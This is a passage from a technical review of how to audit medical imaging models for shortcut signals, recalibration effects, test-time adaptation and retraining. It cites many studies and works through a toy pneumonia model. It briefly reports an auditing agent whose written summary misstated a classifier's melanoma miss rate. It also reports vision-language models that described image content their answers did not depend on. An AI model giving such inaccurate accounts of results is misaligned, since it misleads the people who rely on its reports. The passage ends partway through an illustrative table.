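The team also tested whether the maps added anything to the confidence score. They fitted an error detector on half of the NIH patients, using confidence and the agreement between the model's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. They then added enrichment and tested both versions on the other patients. Enrichment gave no useful improvement for either model at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out AUROC gains above 0.011. In Hanoi, it lowered the AUROC of the convolutional network's detector by 0.023.

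The detector got worse because the relation between map concentration and correctness had reversed. At NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such findings were more often right. Two other attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, shifted in the same direction. Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings, because within single findings enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals. NIH's noisy labels may also have contributed, since some of its "false alarms" were probably real findings that the reports omitted.

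Refitting the detector on local patients corrected the sign in Hanoi but gave no reliable improvement for reported findings. It helped somewhat with findings the models had missed, by up to 0.052 at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a hospital with enough labelled cases to refit the detector would get more from using them to reset its thresholds.

The convolutional network's maps have a further limitation. Its last layer averages each feature map k over the image and adds up the averages with weights w_k and a constant b. The full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, is M = Σ w_k A_k, where A_k is the feature map. Adding M up over all its cells therefore gives

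Σ M = (number of cells) × (score − b)

The map shows where the score came from, but it is computed from the same numbers as the score, so it isn't an independent check. The study covers only one way of summarising a map and involved no doctors, so a radiologist might notice things that the enrichment score misses.

### The same edits at both hospitals

A more direct approach is to repeat the interventions at each hospital on similar patients. An auditor could do this in five steps:

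1. Run a reference set, meaning a fixed collection of X-rays, through the software at both hospitals and compare the outputs. They should be identical, but Chapagai and colleagues found that two versions of one software library changed 553 of the transformer's 305,676 decisions at NIH, and moved one probability by 0.19.
2. Pair each patient at the new hospital with one from the original hospital who has the same diagnosis and a similar severity, age and sex. Leave the suspect signal out of the matching.
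3. Make the same edits to both X-rays. Remove the marker or add one, and separately erase the clinical finding. For each edit, make a control edit of equal size elsewhere in the image.
4. Measure each change in log-odds, subtract the change from the control edit, and compare the two hospitals.
5. Among all patients, not just the matched ones, measure how common the signal is at each hospital and how strongly it goes with the disease.

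A real network's response to a marker can depend on the rest of the image, including the contrast that a different scanner produces, so the marker's average effect can differ between hospitals. This makes it worth testing the same network again after transfer, although a second test would be pointless for the toy model, where adding the marker always adds 1.5.

Matching patients on their findings and measuring a marker's effect in log-odds both help prevent false differences between hospitals. In the toy model, adding a marker raises the risk by 13.5 percentage points if the lungs are clear and by 35.3 if there is an opacity. If 20% of patients have an opacity at one hospital and 60% at the other, the average effect is 17.9 points at the first and 26.6 at the second, although the model's weight for the marker is the same at both. Either method removes this difference in the toy model, but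 neither is sufficient alone for a real network, so it is safer to use both.

The results need to be read together:

| Effect of the edits at the new hospital | Link between marker and disease there | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Marker matters as much as before | Same as before | The shortcut still works, and accuracy will look fine |
| Marker matters as much as before | Weaker or reversed | The marker now makes predictions worse |
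| Marker matters less | Any | The network may not recognise the local marker |
| Erasing the finding matters less | Any | The network uses less of the clinical evidence on these images |

The last row is the most serious, and an auditor comparing accuracy could easily miss it if a shortcut made up for the loss. For the third row, the auditor should paste in the original hospital's marker as well as the local one. If only the original marker has an effect, the shortcut is dormant and could return when the new hospital changes its equipment.

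The marker swaps by DeGrave and colleagues, with random patches as controls, are a good model for step 3. The main practical difficulty is the small sample. Indiana has only 39 pneumonia cases, and matching would leave even fewer pairs, so failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

### An agent that chooses the stress tests

Before a model arrives at a new hospital, there may be no local X-rays to edit. The developer can still simulate some of the differences, for instance by dimming the images, but has to guess which ones matter. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, hand this choice to a language model. Their system, ModelAuditor, works on image classifiers:

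1. The user supplies the classifier and some sample images. The agent asks what the classifier is for, which errors matter most, and what equipment and patients it will meet.
2. Two copies of the language model debate which performance measures to use. One proposes and the other criticises, until there are no further objections.
3. They debate again to choose from 22 kinds of alteration, such as changes in brightness, zoom, blur or tissue stain, and decide how strong each should be.
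4. The software applies the alterations to a tenth of the images and measures the damage.
5. The agent writes a report and answers questions about it.

An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about half a dollar.

In one test, the user told the agent that rural clinics would use a melanoma classifier with smartphone cameras. The classifier was SIIM-ISIC, which DeGrave's group also included in its later dermatology audit. The agent chose tests for lighting, zoom and compression. Modest changes in brightness lowered the share of melanomas the classifier caught from 59% to 47%. On a separate collection of badly lit and badly cropped photographs, its AUROC was over 15% lower, as the agent's warnings had suggested. But the agent wrote in its report that the brightness problem meant missing "every third melanoma", when the classifier actually missed more than half, so users should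 check the agent's plain-language summaries against the numbers.

Kuhn and Buettner also retrained networks on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images, using the alterations the agent recommended, and tested them on data from other hospitals. They report that this recovered 15% to 25% of the lost performance, more than a standard set of alterations did. On skin images from an Australian clinic, networks trained with the standard set performed worse than those trained with no alterations.

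The alterations in the catalogue change how an image looks but not what its signals indicate about the patient. Dimming every X-ray will reveal a network that needs bright images, but it won't reveal that the portable marker, a sign of severe illness at one hospital, appears on every X-ray at the next. To test for that change, the auditor has to ask the new hospital how it uses its scanners, then edit the marker and recompute the risks with the local frequencies.

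## Recalibration and adaptation without labels

The usual correction for a transferred model whose risks are too high or too low is logistic recalibration,

new log-odds = a + b × (old log-odds)

with a and b fitted to local patients. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains how to read them. For a model that is already well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is below 1, the model's weights are too large for these patients, so its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. If b is 1 and a is negative, the model overestimates risk across the board.

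### The toy model after recalibration

Suppose a hospital's patients give a = −0.5 and b = 0.8. The toy pneumonia model becomes

−0.5 + 0.8 × (−3 + 2 × opacity + 1.5 × marker) = −2.9 + 1.6 × opacity + 1.2 × marker

| Lung opacity | Portable marker | Old risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| no | yes | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| yes | no | 26.9% | 21.4% |
| yes | yes | 62.2% | 47.5% |

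Both weights have shrunk by a fifth. The marker still counts for three quarters as much as the opacity, and the four kinds of patient are still in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. An auditor who repeats only the marker edit will find that its effect has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2, and may report that the shortcut is weaker. Repeating the opacity edit as well would show that the effect of the clinical evidence has fallen by the same proportion.

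Recalibration can still change who gets treated. At a 10% threshold, it changes nobody's treatment, and patients with clear lungs and a portable marker are still treated. At 25%, patients with an opacity but no marker fall below the threshold, while those with both stay above it. An opacity was enough for treatment before recalibration, but now the patient also needs a marker. At 50%, patients with both fall below the threshold and nobody is treated.

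Acting on the new risks at 25% selects exactly the same patients as acting on the old ones at 32%. This kind of recalibration therefore has the same effect on decisions as resetting a threshold that has failed at a new site.

### Better calibration with the same evidence

A correction based only on the model's score gives the same result for all patients with the same score, whether that score comes from the lungs or from the scanner.

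Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of pneumonia for each of 100 patients at a new hospital. Half have a faint opacity and a true risk of 30%, and half have only the marker and a true risk of 4%. On average 17 of the 100 will have pneumonia, so recalibration changes the prediction to 17%. The calibration plot is now perfect at 17%, but the predicted risk is far too low for the 50 patients with an opacity and about four times too high for the other 50.

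*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* calls the result of recalibration "weak" calibration. Strong calibration would require the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of input values, which the paper describes as utopian in practice. A developer has to correct individual weights to get closer to strong calibration.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* describes a model of highly drug-resistant hospital infections. The model's calibration error (the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies) was 0.058 in cross-validation and 0.353 on patients from 2024. Recalibration with isotonic regression reduced the error to about zero, but this method always does so on the patients used to fit it, so that result means little unless it was measured on other patients. The Brier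 score (the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome) improved from 0.326 to 0.207 but stayed well above the 0.088 of cross-validation. The 2024 patients may have been harder to predict, which the calibration error would not show.

### Which variants keep the evidence basis

| Variant | What it does | Effect on the evidence basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | Adds a to every patient's log-odds | None, measured in log-odds |
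| Intercept and slope | Also multiplies the log-odds by b | Scales every effect by b |
| Temperature scaling | Divides the log-odds by a number T | Scales every effect by 1/T |
| Isotonic regression | Maps scores to risks with a rising staircase | Can erase some effects by creating ties |
| Separate fits by subgroup or site | Gives each group its own a and b | Turns group membership into a signal |
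| Model revision | Refits every weight | Can change or reverse any effect |

Developers mostly use temperature scaling for neural networks, which tend to be overconfident. With two possible outcomes, it is logistic recalibration with a = 0 and b = 1/T. With three or more diagnoses, it doesn't change each patient's most likely diagnosis, but it can change how patients rank by their risk of any one diagnosis.

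Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose the toy model's four kinds of patient are equally common and, in order of score, have pneumonia rates of 5%, 20%, 15% and 40%. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm merges them at 17.5%. Patients with only a marker and patients with only an opacity now get the same risk. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to pneumonia, the rates might be 5%, 5%, 27% and 27%, and isotonic regression would remove the marker's effect. This works only because the toy model has four possible scores, one for each kind of patient. A real network gives the same score to patients with different signals, as in the example of the 100 patients.

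Recalibration can be impossible with a small sample because every patient in it may have the same outcome. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulates recalibration on 100 or 500 local patients and counts such cases as failures. With an outcome rate of 3%, about 1 in 20 random samples of 100 patients would include no one with the outcome.

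Fitting each subgroup or site separately makes the predicted risk depend on the subgroup or site as well as the image. If one hospital adds −0.5 to the log-odds and another adds 0.3, the same X-ray with an opacity and no marker gets a risk of 18% at the first and 33% at the second. If the groups are men and women, changing the recorded sex changes the risk, even though the network never received the patient's sex. This dependence can be useful, since a hospital that fitted a separate intercept for portable X-rays could cancel the marker's effect if someone suspected the marker. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, the remedy for the mammography software update that tripled recalls was to recalibrate the decision thresholds to the software version, so the recall decision depends on the version as well as the image.

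Model revision should be grouped with retraining because it refits the weights. In *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, recalibrating a model of complications after lung surgery multiplied every weight by about 1.34, whereas revision changed the weight for opening the chest from 0.497 to −0.917. Opening the chest therefore lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. This reversal could not be detected from the AUROC, which went from 0.694 to 0.703.

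### How statisticians choose an update

Reporting guidance in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* says that researchers should measure a model's performance on the new patients before they update it. The choice of update then depends on how much the local data can support. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose three likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well two versions of a model fit the local patients:

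1. Compare the fully revised model with the original. If the revised one doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept. If it doesn't fit significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the model after a new intercept and slope. If it doesn't fit significantly better, use the recalibrated model. If it does, use the revised one.

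The order keeps the chance of an unnecessary update close to 5%. The team tried the procedure on a model for indolent prostate cancer, the kind that may never need treatment. Of the original clinical patients, 20% had it, compared with 49% of 278 men in a Rotterdam screening study. The procedure selected a new intercept, which added 2.58 to everyone's log-odds. Revision overfitted the sample and reversed the sign of one biopsy grade's coefficient, without improving the ranking of patients.

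A model predicting death after head injury had a fitted slope of 1.25 when tested on 822 patients. The procedure still selected revision, which raised the weight for two unreactive pupils from 0.97 to 1.63 and gave one kind of limb movement a small weight of the opposite sign. In smaller samples of the same patients, it mostly selected recalibration or no update.

If the procedure selects only a new intercept from a small sample, that is therefore weak evidence that the signals still relate to the outcome as they did before. The procedure also works only for models with few weights, since no hospital could re-estimate the millions of weights in an image network this way.

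There is good reason to be cautious about revising a model when outcomes are scarce. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, froze a 14-item score in 2015 and tested it on US school surveys up to 2023. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. They then updated the score using samples of different sizes. With 250 students, of whom about 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, refitting lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04, and a new intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 2,000 students, a new intercept met the team's standard for close calibration in 92% to 100% of repetitions.

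Ma and colleagues follow the usual rule of thumb, which is to recalibrate a model when only its average predicted risk is wrong. They add that refitting requires enough cases and a second sample to check the result.

As in the toy model, that rule can miss a change in the underlying associations. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, which a new baseline risk corrects, from structural drift, in which the correct weights change. In its Silesian intensive-care registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between periods from 2010 to 2020. Because these changes partly offset one another, a model with fixed weights still ranked patients well and had a calibration slope near 1, so by the usual tests a new intercept would have been enough.

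### How long a recalibration lasts

The best long-term evidence comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which followed three models through 1.7 million operations on US veterans. The models, trained on 2013 data, predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. From 2014 to 2023, software monitored their calibration and chose an update when calibration got worse. The software could recalibrate a model but not refit it.

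| Model | Recalibrations in ten years |
|---|---|
| Death | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

Some recalibrations lasted less than a year, while the death model needed none after 2018. Recalibrating on a fixed yearly schedule would have been too slow at the start of the pandemic and unnecessary in most other years.

The readmission model also shows the threshold effect at scale. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases to 7.3%, and recalibration made the predicted risks accurate again. But with the threshold still at 8.8%, the updated model caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start, while the model without updates caught a larger share.

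Recalibrating the pneumonia model with a single correction for all patients improved calibration more for men than for women, who accounted for only 9% of the operations. In later years, the gap between the sexes was larger than it would have been without updates. Other gaps narrowed or stayed the same. A hospital could use separate corrections for men and women, but this would make sex a signal in the predictions.

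A model can be checked often without being updated often. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, closed testing selected no update at 12 of 24 quarterly checks, a new intercept at three, a new intercept and slope at four and a refit at five. The evidence on unneeded updates is mixed. In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating when nothing had changed made calibration slightly worse. Ma and colleagues found that unneeded updates mainly added noise, while *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that they generally did no harm.

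A model's earlier recalibration also shouldn't be carried over to a new site. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* tested two versions of the tool on Swiss inpatients. The original was well calibrated, but the recalibrated version consistently underestimated the risk of delirium.

### Adapting a network to unlabelled images

Recalibration requires local patients with known outcomes, whereas test-time adaptation needs only the images and adjusts the model or its prediction rule to them during use. This is attractive in pathology, where expert labels are expensive and slides vary with each laboratory's stains and scanners.

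The simplest method works on batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that standardises an internal feature x:

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned parameters. Batch-normalisation adaptation replaces μ and σ with values computed from local images to cancel differences such as a darker stain, and leaves γ and β unchanged.

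It can also change what the model relies on. Suppose the toy model's marker passes through such a step. The marker appears on 30% of X-rays at the original hospital and 90% at the new one, so its standard deviation falls from 0.46 to 0.30. Dividing by 0.30 instead of 0.46 raises the marker's weight from 1.5 to 2.3. If opacities are equally common at both hospitals, their weight stays at 2, so the marker now counts for more than the opacity even though nobody has retrained the model. Recalibration cannot cause this change, because it multiplies both weights by the same number.

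### Seventeen methods on tissue images

*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith V. M. and colleagues, 2026) compares how much 17 such methods, counting "no adaptation" as one, change a model's explanations. In the first of two tasks, networks trained to detect tumour in lymph-node tissue adapted to each of five hospitals; in the second, networks trained on nine classes of bowel tissue adapted to a second group of patients. The study had 2,958 runs, with five networks and five or seven repetitions of each combination.

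For each run, the team computed attribution maps for the same images before and after adaptation, mainly with integrated gradients. The Explanation Stability Index (ESI) is the plain average of six measures of agreement between the two maps:

| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Local patterns of light and dark |
| Cosine similarity | The maps as two long lists of numbers |
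| Spearman correlation, rescaled to 0–1 | The ranking of the pixels |
| Overlap of the top 20% | The highest-scoring areas |
| 1 − symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence | The share of attribution at each pixel |
| 1 − Wasserstein distance | How far attribution would have to move to turn one map into the other |

The team scales both distances to lie between 0 and 1. An ESI of 1 means that the map did not change. These are the results for seven of the methods:

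| Method | ESI, all networks | ESI, ResNet-50 | ESI, EfficientNet-B3 | Change in AUROC | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 0.786 | 0.633 | 0.479 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Tent | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.482 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| CoTTA | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.776 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| RoTTA | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.779 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| SICL | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
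| LAME | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| T3A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |

Tent adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. CoTTA and RoTTA keep updating the network as images arrive, guided by a slowly changing copy of it. SICL, LAME and T3A leave the backbone (everything before the final classification step) fixed and change only how the system turns the backbone's output into a prediction.

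The average score of 0.786 for batch-normalisation adaptation understates how much it disrupts the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3. The other three networks are transformers, which have no batch-normalisation statistics to replace, so they scored 1.000 and raised the average. The benchmark does not show that transformers are inherently more stable, because the team let the adaptation methods change only a small part of them.

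The maps changed more with more adaptation. Tent's ESI fell steadily from 0.890 to 0.864 as the number of steps per batch increased from one to eight, while batch size made little difference. CoTTA and RoTTA also changed the maps more on the nine-class task than on the tumour task.

No method raised the average AUROC by more than 0.001, so a laboratory using the convolutional networks would have ended up with a different set of explanations and almost no gain in accuracy.

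#### Stable maps and damaged calibration

In 54 runs, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 but the calibration error rose by more than 0.05. LAME caused 31 of these failures (18% of its 174 runs) and T3A caused 20 (11% of its 174 runs), although both methods had a perfect ESI. Checking accuracy and explanations together would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Bahumanya and colleagues rightly conclude that developers should report accuracy, calibration and explanation stability separately, but a perfect ESI for these methods is even less informative than they suggest. T3A replaces the templates that the final step uses to recognise each class. Its AUROC fell by 0.134, so it must have changed how the model ranks the images, and the predictions can't depend on the same signals in the same way as before. The maps probably stayed identical because they describe the fixed backbone, not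 the new final step. LAME makes predictions agree among similar images, so an image's result also depends on which other images are in the batch, which a map of a single image can't show.

A low ESI is also ambiguous. It shows that the attribution maps changed, but some change may be appropriate if the new slides have a different stain, and attribution maps don't reliably show what a model relies on. The ranking of the 17 methods also depended on how the team computed the maps, with a correlation of only 0.56 between the rankings from integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The tests used small patches of tissue instead of whole slides, and no pathologist looked at the maps.

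An auditor can test whether adaptation changed the evidence the model relies on by saving a copy of the adapted model and repeating the image edits made for the original. If the adaptation method uses statistics from the current batch, the auditor also has to keep the other images in the batch the same, because changing them can change the prediction for an unedited image.

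## Retraining and fine-tuning

Test-time adaptation usually changes a small part of a network, but retraining and fine-tuning can change every parameter. Developers retrain for good reasons, such as new scanners or a known fault, and normally release the new version if it is at least as accurate as the old one. But equal accuracy is weak evidence that two versions rely on the same signals, because most training data allow many solutions that score equally well. The new data can also be worse than the old, for instance if the model's own alerts have altered the labels.

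### Two versions with the same AUROC

Underspecification means that the training data and accuracy test do not determine which of several solutions a developer gets. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues popularized the term in machine learning with a 2020 paper.

The toy pneumonia model shows how it works. Call the existing model version A, with a weight of 2 for the opacity and 1.5 for the portable-scanner marker. Retraining produces version B, which has the two weights swapped. Each hospital has 100 patients of each kind:

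| Patients | Pneumonia, original hospital | Pneumonia, new hospital | Risk from A | Risk from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 5 | 5 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Marker only | 20 | 5 | 18.2% | 26.9% |
| Opacity only | 20 | 27 | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| Both | 60 | 27 | 62.2% | 62.2% |

Version A ranks the opacity-only patients above the marker-only patients, and version B does the opposite. At the original hospital the two groups have the same rate of pneumonia, so swapping them gains as many correctly ordered pairs as it loses, and both versions have an AUROC of 0.77. With a decision threshold of 25%, the two versions give opposite decisions for half of all patients. Their sensitivity and specificity are still identical, because each version flags 200 patients, of whom 80 have pneumonia.

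At the new hospital, where the marker no longer predicts disease, the AUROC is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. At the same threshold, A flags 54 of the 64 patients with pneumonia and B flags 32.

Training this small formula to completion on the original hospital's data would give the two signals equal weights, because the data are symmetrical. A network with millions of parameters usually has no single best solution, and the solution it reaches depends partly on chance, such as the order in which it receives the training images.

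### Changing only the seed

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. If two training runs use the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds, any difference between the resulting models is due to chance.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how much such differences affect attributions. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121 several times to detect edema, using a collection of 77,483 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was about 76% and varied by about one percentage point between runs. They then computed SHAP values from two of the trained networks for the same X-rays, and trained a simple classifier to tell which network each set of values came from. If M is the accuracy of that classifier, then

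consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |M − 0.5|

A consistency of 1 means the classifier can only guess, and 0 means it is always right. The networks scored 0.33 with SHAP, which corresponds to a classifier that is right about 83% of the time, and 0.17 with integrated gradients. Combining three networks by vote barely helped (0.34 with SHAP).

The study also reports a consistency of 0.94 for support vector machines, an older kind of model, but that figure comes from pictures of handwritten digits. Neural networks scored between 0 and 0.22 on the same pictures. The scores differ because training a support vector machine is a problem with one best solution, so the seed hardly affects the result.

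Watson and colleagues conclude that the networks themselves learned different features. That is plausible, but their classifier receives a value for every pixel, so it can separate two networks by a faint, consistent difference in the background even if both rely mainly on the lungs. They also measured the classifier's accuracy on its training data, which tends to exaggerate how separable two sets of maps are. Adding and erasing the same signals in both networks' inputs would have tested the conclusion directly.

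The result still matters for comparing model versions. If a model's attributions change after a developer retrains it on new data, some of that change would have occurred even if the developer had retrained it on the old data with a different random seed.

### Patients whose prediction flips

A prediction flip occurs when two versions of a model give the same patient different decisions. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) counted flips in models for children and young people with type 1 diabetes. The four datasets together contained about 11,300 weekly observations from 496 participants under 20 who wore continuous glucose monitors. The models predicted whether a week would be high-risk, meaning more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

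The team divided each dataset into six batches by date and compared four ways of updating a logistic regression model as each batch arrived. They tested every version on the following batch, and also on a fixed 10% of patients kept out of training, so that a change in the patients could not pass for a change in the model. The ranges below cover the team's four subgroup analyses:

| Strategy | Data used for each update | AUROC | Disagreement between models trained on resampled data |
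|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | None | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Last batch | Most recent batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random subset | As many past cases as one batch holds | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Full retraining | All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Models retrained on all the data were as accurate as those retrained on a random subset, but chance affected their predictions less. Retraining on only the latest batch was hardly better than not retraining. None of these models ranks patients well, so the comparison may differ for a stronger model.

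From one model version to the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. More than a fifth of predictions flipped for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger children. The rate was also higher in lower-income households (5.4% against 3.6%). Overall accuracy did not always reveal these differences.

The team also compared sets of fully retrained models that were all close to the best accuracy available at the same stage. Pairs of these models disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions, so a developer who picks among them by accuracy alone is unknowingly choosing which children get an alert.

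Flips count changed decisions, so they can exaggerate or miss a change in the evidence behind those decisions. A patient whose risk moves from 9.9% to 10.1% flips at a 10% threshold, although the risk has barely changed. In the toy example, patients with both signals get 62.2% from both versions, so they never flip, but the marker accounts for more of that risk in version B. Flips are more useful once an auditor sorts them by signal. Every toy patient who loses an alert has an opacity and no marker, and every patient who gains one has a marker and no opacity, so the auditor knows what to edit next.

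### Attribution maps before and after fine-tuning

For an image model, developers often compare attribution maps from the two versions instead. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that the result can depend on the attribution method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the data, then fine-tuned almost the whole network for the next ten.

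They compared versions of the networks from the end of the first and second phases, using 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. They produced heatmaps for each image with two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ computes its weights from higher-order gradients. They then marked the area where the heatmap exceeded a fixed level, and divided the area marked in both versions by the area marked in either. A score of 1 means the marked area was identical in both versions.

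| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.998 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.995 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.998 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, so a developer could make either network look better by reporting results from only one method.

The reversal is smaller than these averages make it look. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, accounts for over half of each score. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which they class as negligible. Of the five classes, only pneumonia shows a reversal between these two networks. The more solid findings are that ResNet50V2's maps moved most with both methods, and that InceptionV3's score depends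 heavily on the method, falling from 0.720 to 0.404 for COVID-19 images.

The study reports no repeated runs with other seeds, so another run might produce a different ranking. The two versions of each network also differed in overall performance. InceptionV3 improved greatly during fine-tuning, so some change in the evidence it relied on was presumably desirable.

Elangovan and Ting recommend reporting results from at least two attribution methods that use different mathematics. Comparing them would expose results that depend on the method, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what a model relies on.

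Some training choices make attributions change less. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, derived an upper limit on how much gradients can change when a developer fine-tunes a network on slightly different data. The limit rises with the size of the data shift and the curvature of the network's response, and falls with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They tested this on non-medical tabular data, averaging ten trials per experiment. On a dataset of national life expectancy, the strongest weight decay reduced the average change in gradients from 0.201 to 0.010, and the models compared were about equally accurate.

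Part of that drop may be trivial, since weight decay shrinks the gradients themselves and leaves less to change. Stability is also useful only if the original evidence was good, because a setting that keeps a network close to its old parameters will preserve its reliance on a shortcut just as much as its reliance on a clinical sign.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Fine-Tuning Changes*, looked inside the model. Their subject was a general-purpose model of prostate MRI scans that they fine-tuned for several tasks, and they described its embeddings with radiomic features, which are computed measurements of an image's texture and intensity:

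1. Before fine-tuning, train a small two-layer network to predict the model's embedding from a scan's radiomic features.
2. Fine-tune the model.
3. Keep the small network's first layer fixed, and refit its last layer to predict the new embeddings.
4. Compare the last layer's weights before and after.

Because only the last layer can change, the difference in its weights indicates which radiomic features the embedding now reflects more or less strongly. The team found consistent shifts in sensitivity to texture and intensity, though the shifts differed between tasks. These results give an auditor specific features to test. Intensity is especially suspect because it also varies with scanner settings. But the comparison describes what the embedding encodes, and a classifier may not use all of it. Some internal behaviors may also survive fine-tuning, as the attention head's response to corner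 text did.

### Medical training that weakened the use of images

Vision-language models can come to rely less on images during retraining. Developers often improve these models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. Text-only medical questions can improve the models as much as questions with images do, which raises the concern that training on text teaches a model to ignore the image.

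*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model: the original, one trained further on about 23,000 text-only medical questions, and one trained further on medical questions with images. Each version answered the same 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, with the correct image, with a plain grey image, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

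| Version | Accuracy, correct image | Accuracy lost with a random image | Answers that changed with a random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% |

The version trained on images and text was the most accurate, but its answers became less sensitive to the image. Training on text alone did not reduce this sensitivity. The paper also stresses that the text-trained version scored nine points higher with random images than with correct ones on a set of pathology questions. With 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from 21 points higher to 5 points lower, so this difference could easily be chance.

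The clearest result is on PMC-VQA, whose training questions were used to train the image-trained version. That version scored 57% with the correct image, up from the original's 50%, and 44% with a random image, up from 25%. It had evidently learned regularities in the questions and answer options that help regardless of what the image shows.

The share of changed answers is harder to interpret, because a model that answers more consistently will also change its answers less often. The same-label swap that Lotfinia and colleagues used would separate the two explanations. The two trained versions also learned from different question collections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of including images. A developer should repeat the image-swap test after every round of training, including training on images. The model's written reasoning can't replace the test, because in 38% to 43% of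 replies the models described something they supposedly saw but gave the same answer when the image was replaced.

### Telling a real change from noise

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, argue that explaining each version separately cannot show what an update changed. They propose giving both versions matched inputs, setting a threshold for a meaningful change, adding placebo controls, and checking explanations by intervention. Their paper concerns language models, but the same requirements suit a medical classifier. An auditor could apply them like this:

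1. Fix a reference set that no version has trained on or ever will. Include enough unusual cases, such as markers without opacities, to separate the signals.
2. Before looking at the new version, list the signals to edit, the control edits, and the largest acceptable change for each signal.
3. Train the old recipe several times with different seeds, and do the same with the new recipe.
4. Run these edits on every trained model and measure their effects in the same way as after a transfer.
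5. Compare the difference between recipes with the spread between seeds, and then with the margin.

The reference set is necessary because attributions can shift when only the patients change, as Chapagai and colleagues found between hospitals.

The placebo in step 3 repeats the original training procedure. For fine-tuning, a suitable placebo is to continue training the old model on its old data for as many steps as the real update takes. If the evidence the model relies on changes as much under the placebo as under the real update, the new data are not the reason.

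Suppose that adding a marker has these effects on the log-odds in five runs of each recipe (the numbers are invented):

| Recipe | Effect of the marker in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.5 |
| New data | 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 | 1.8 |

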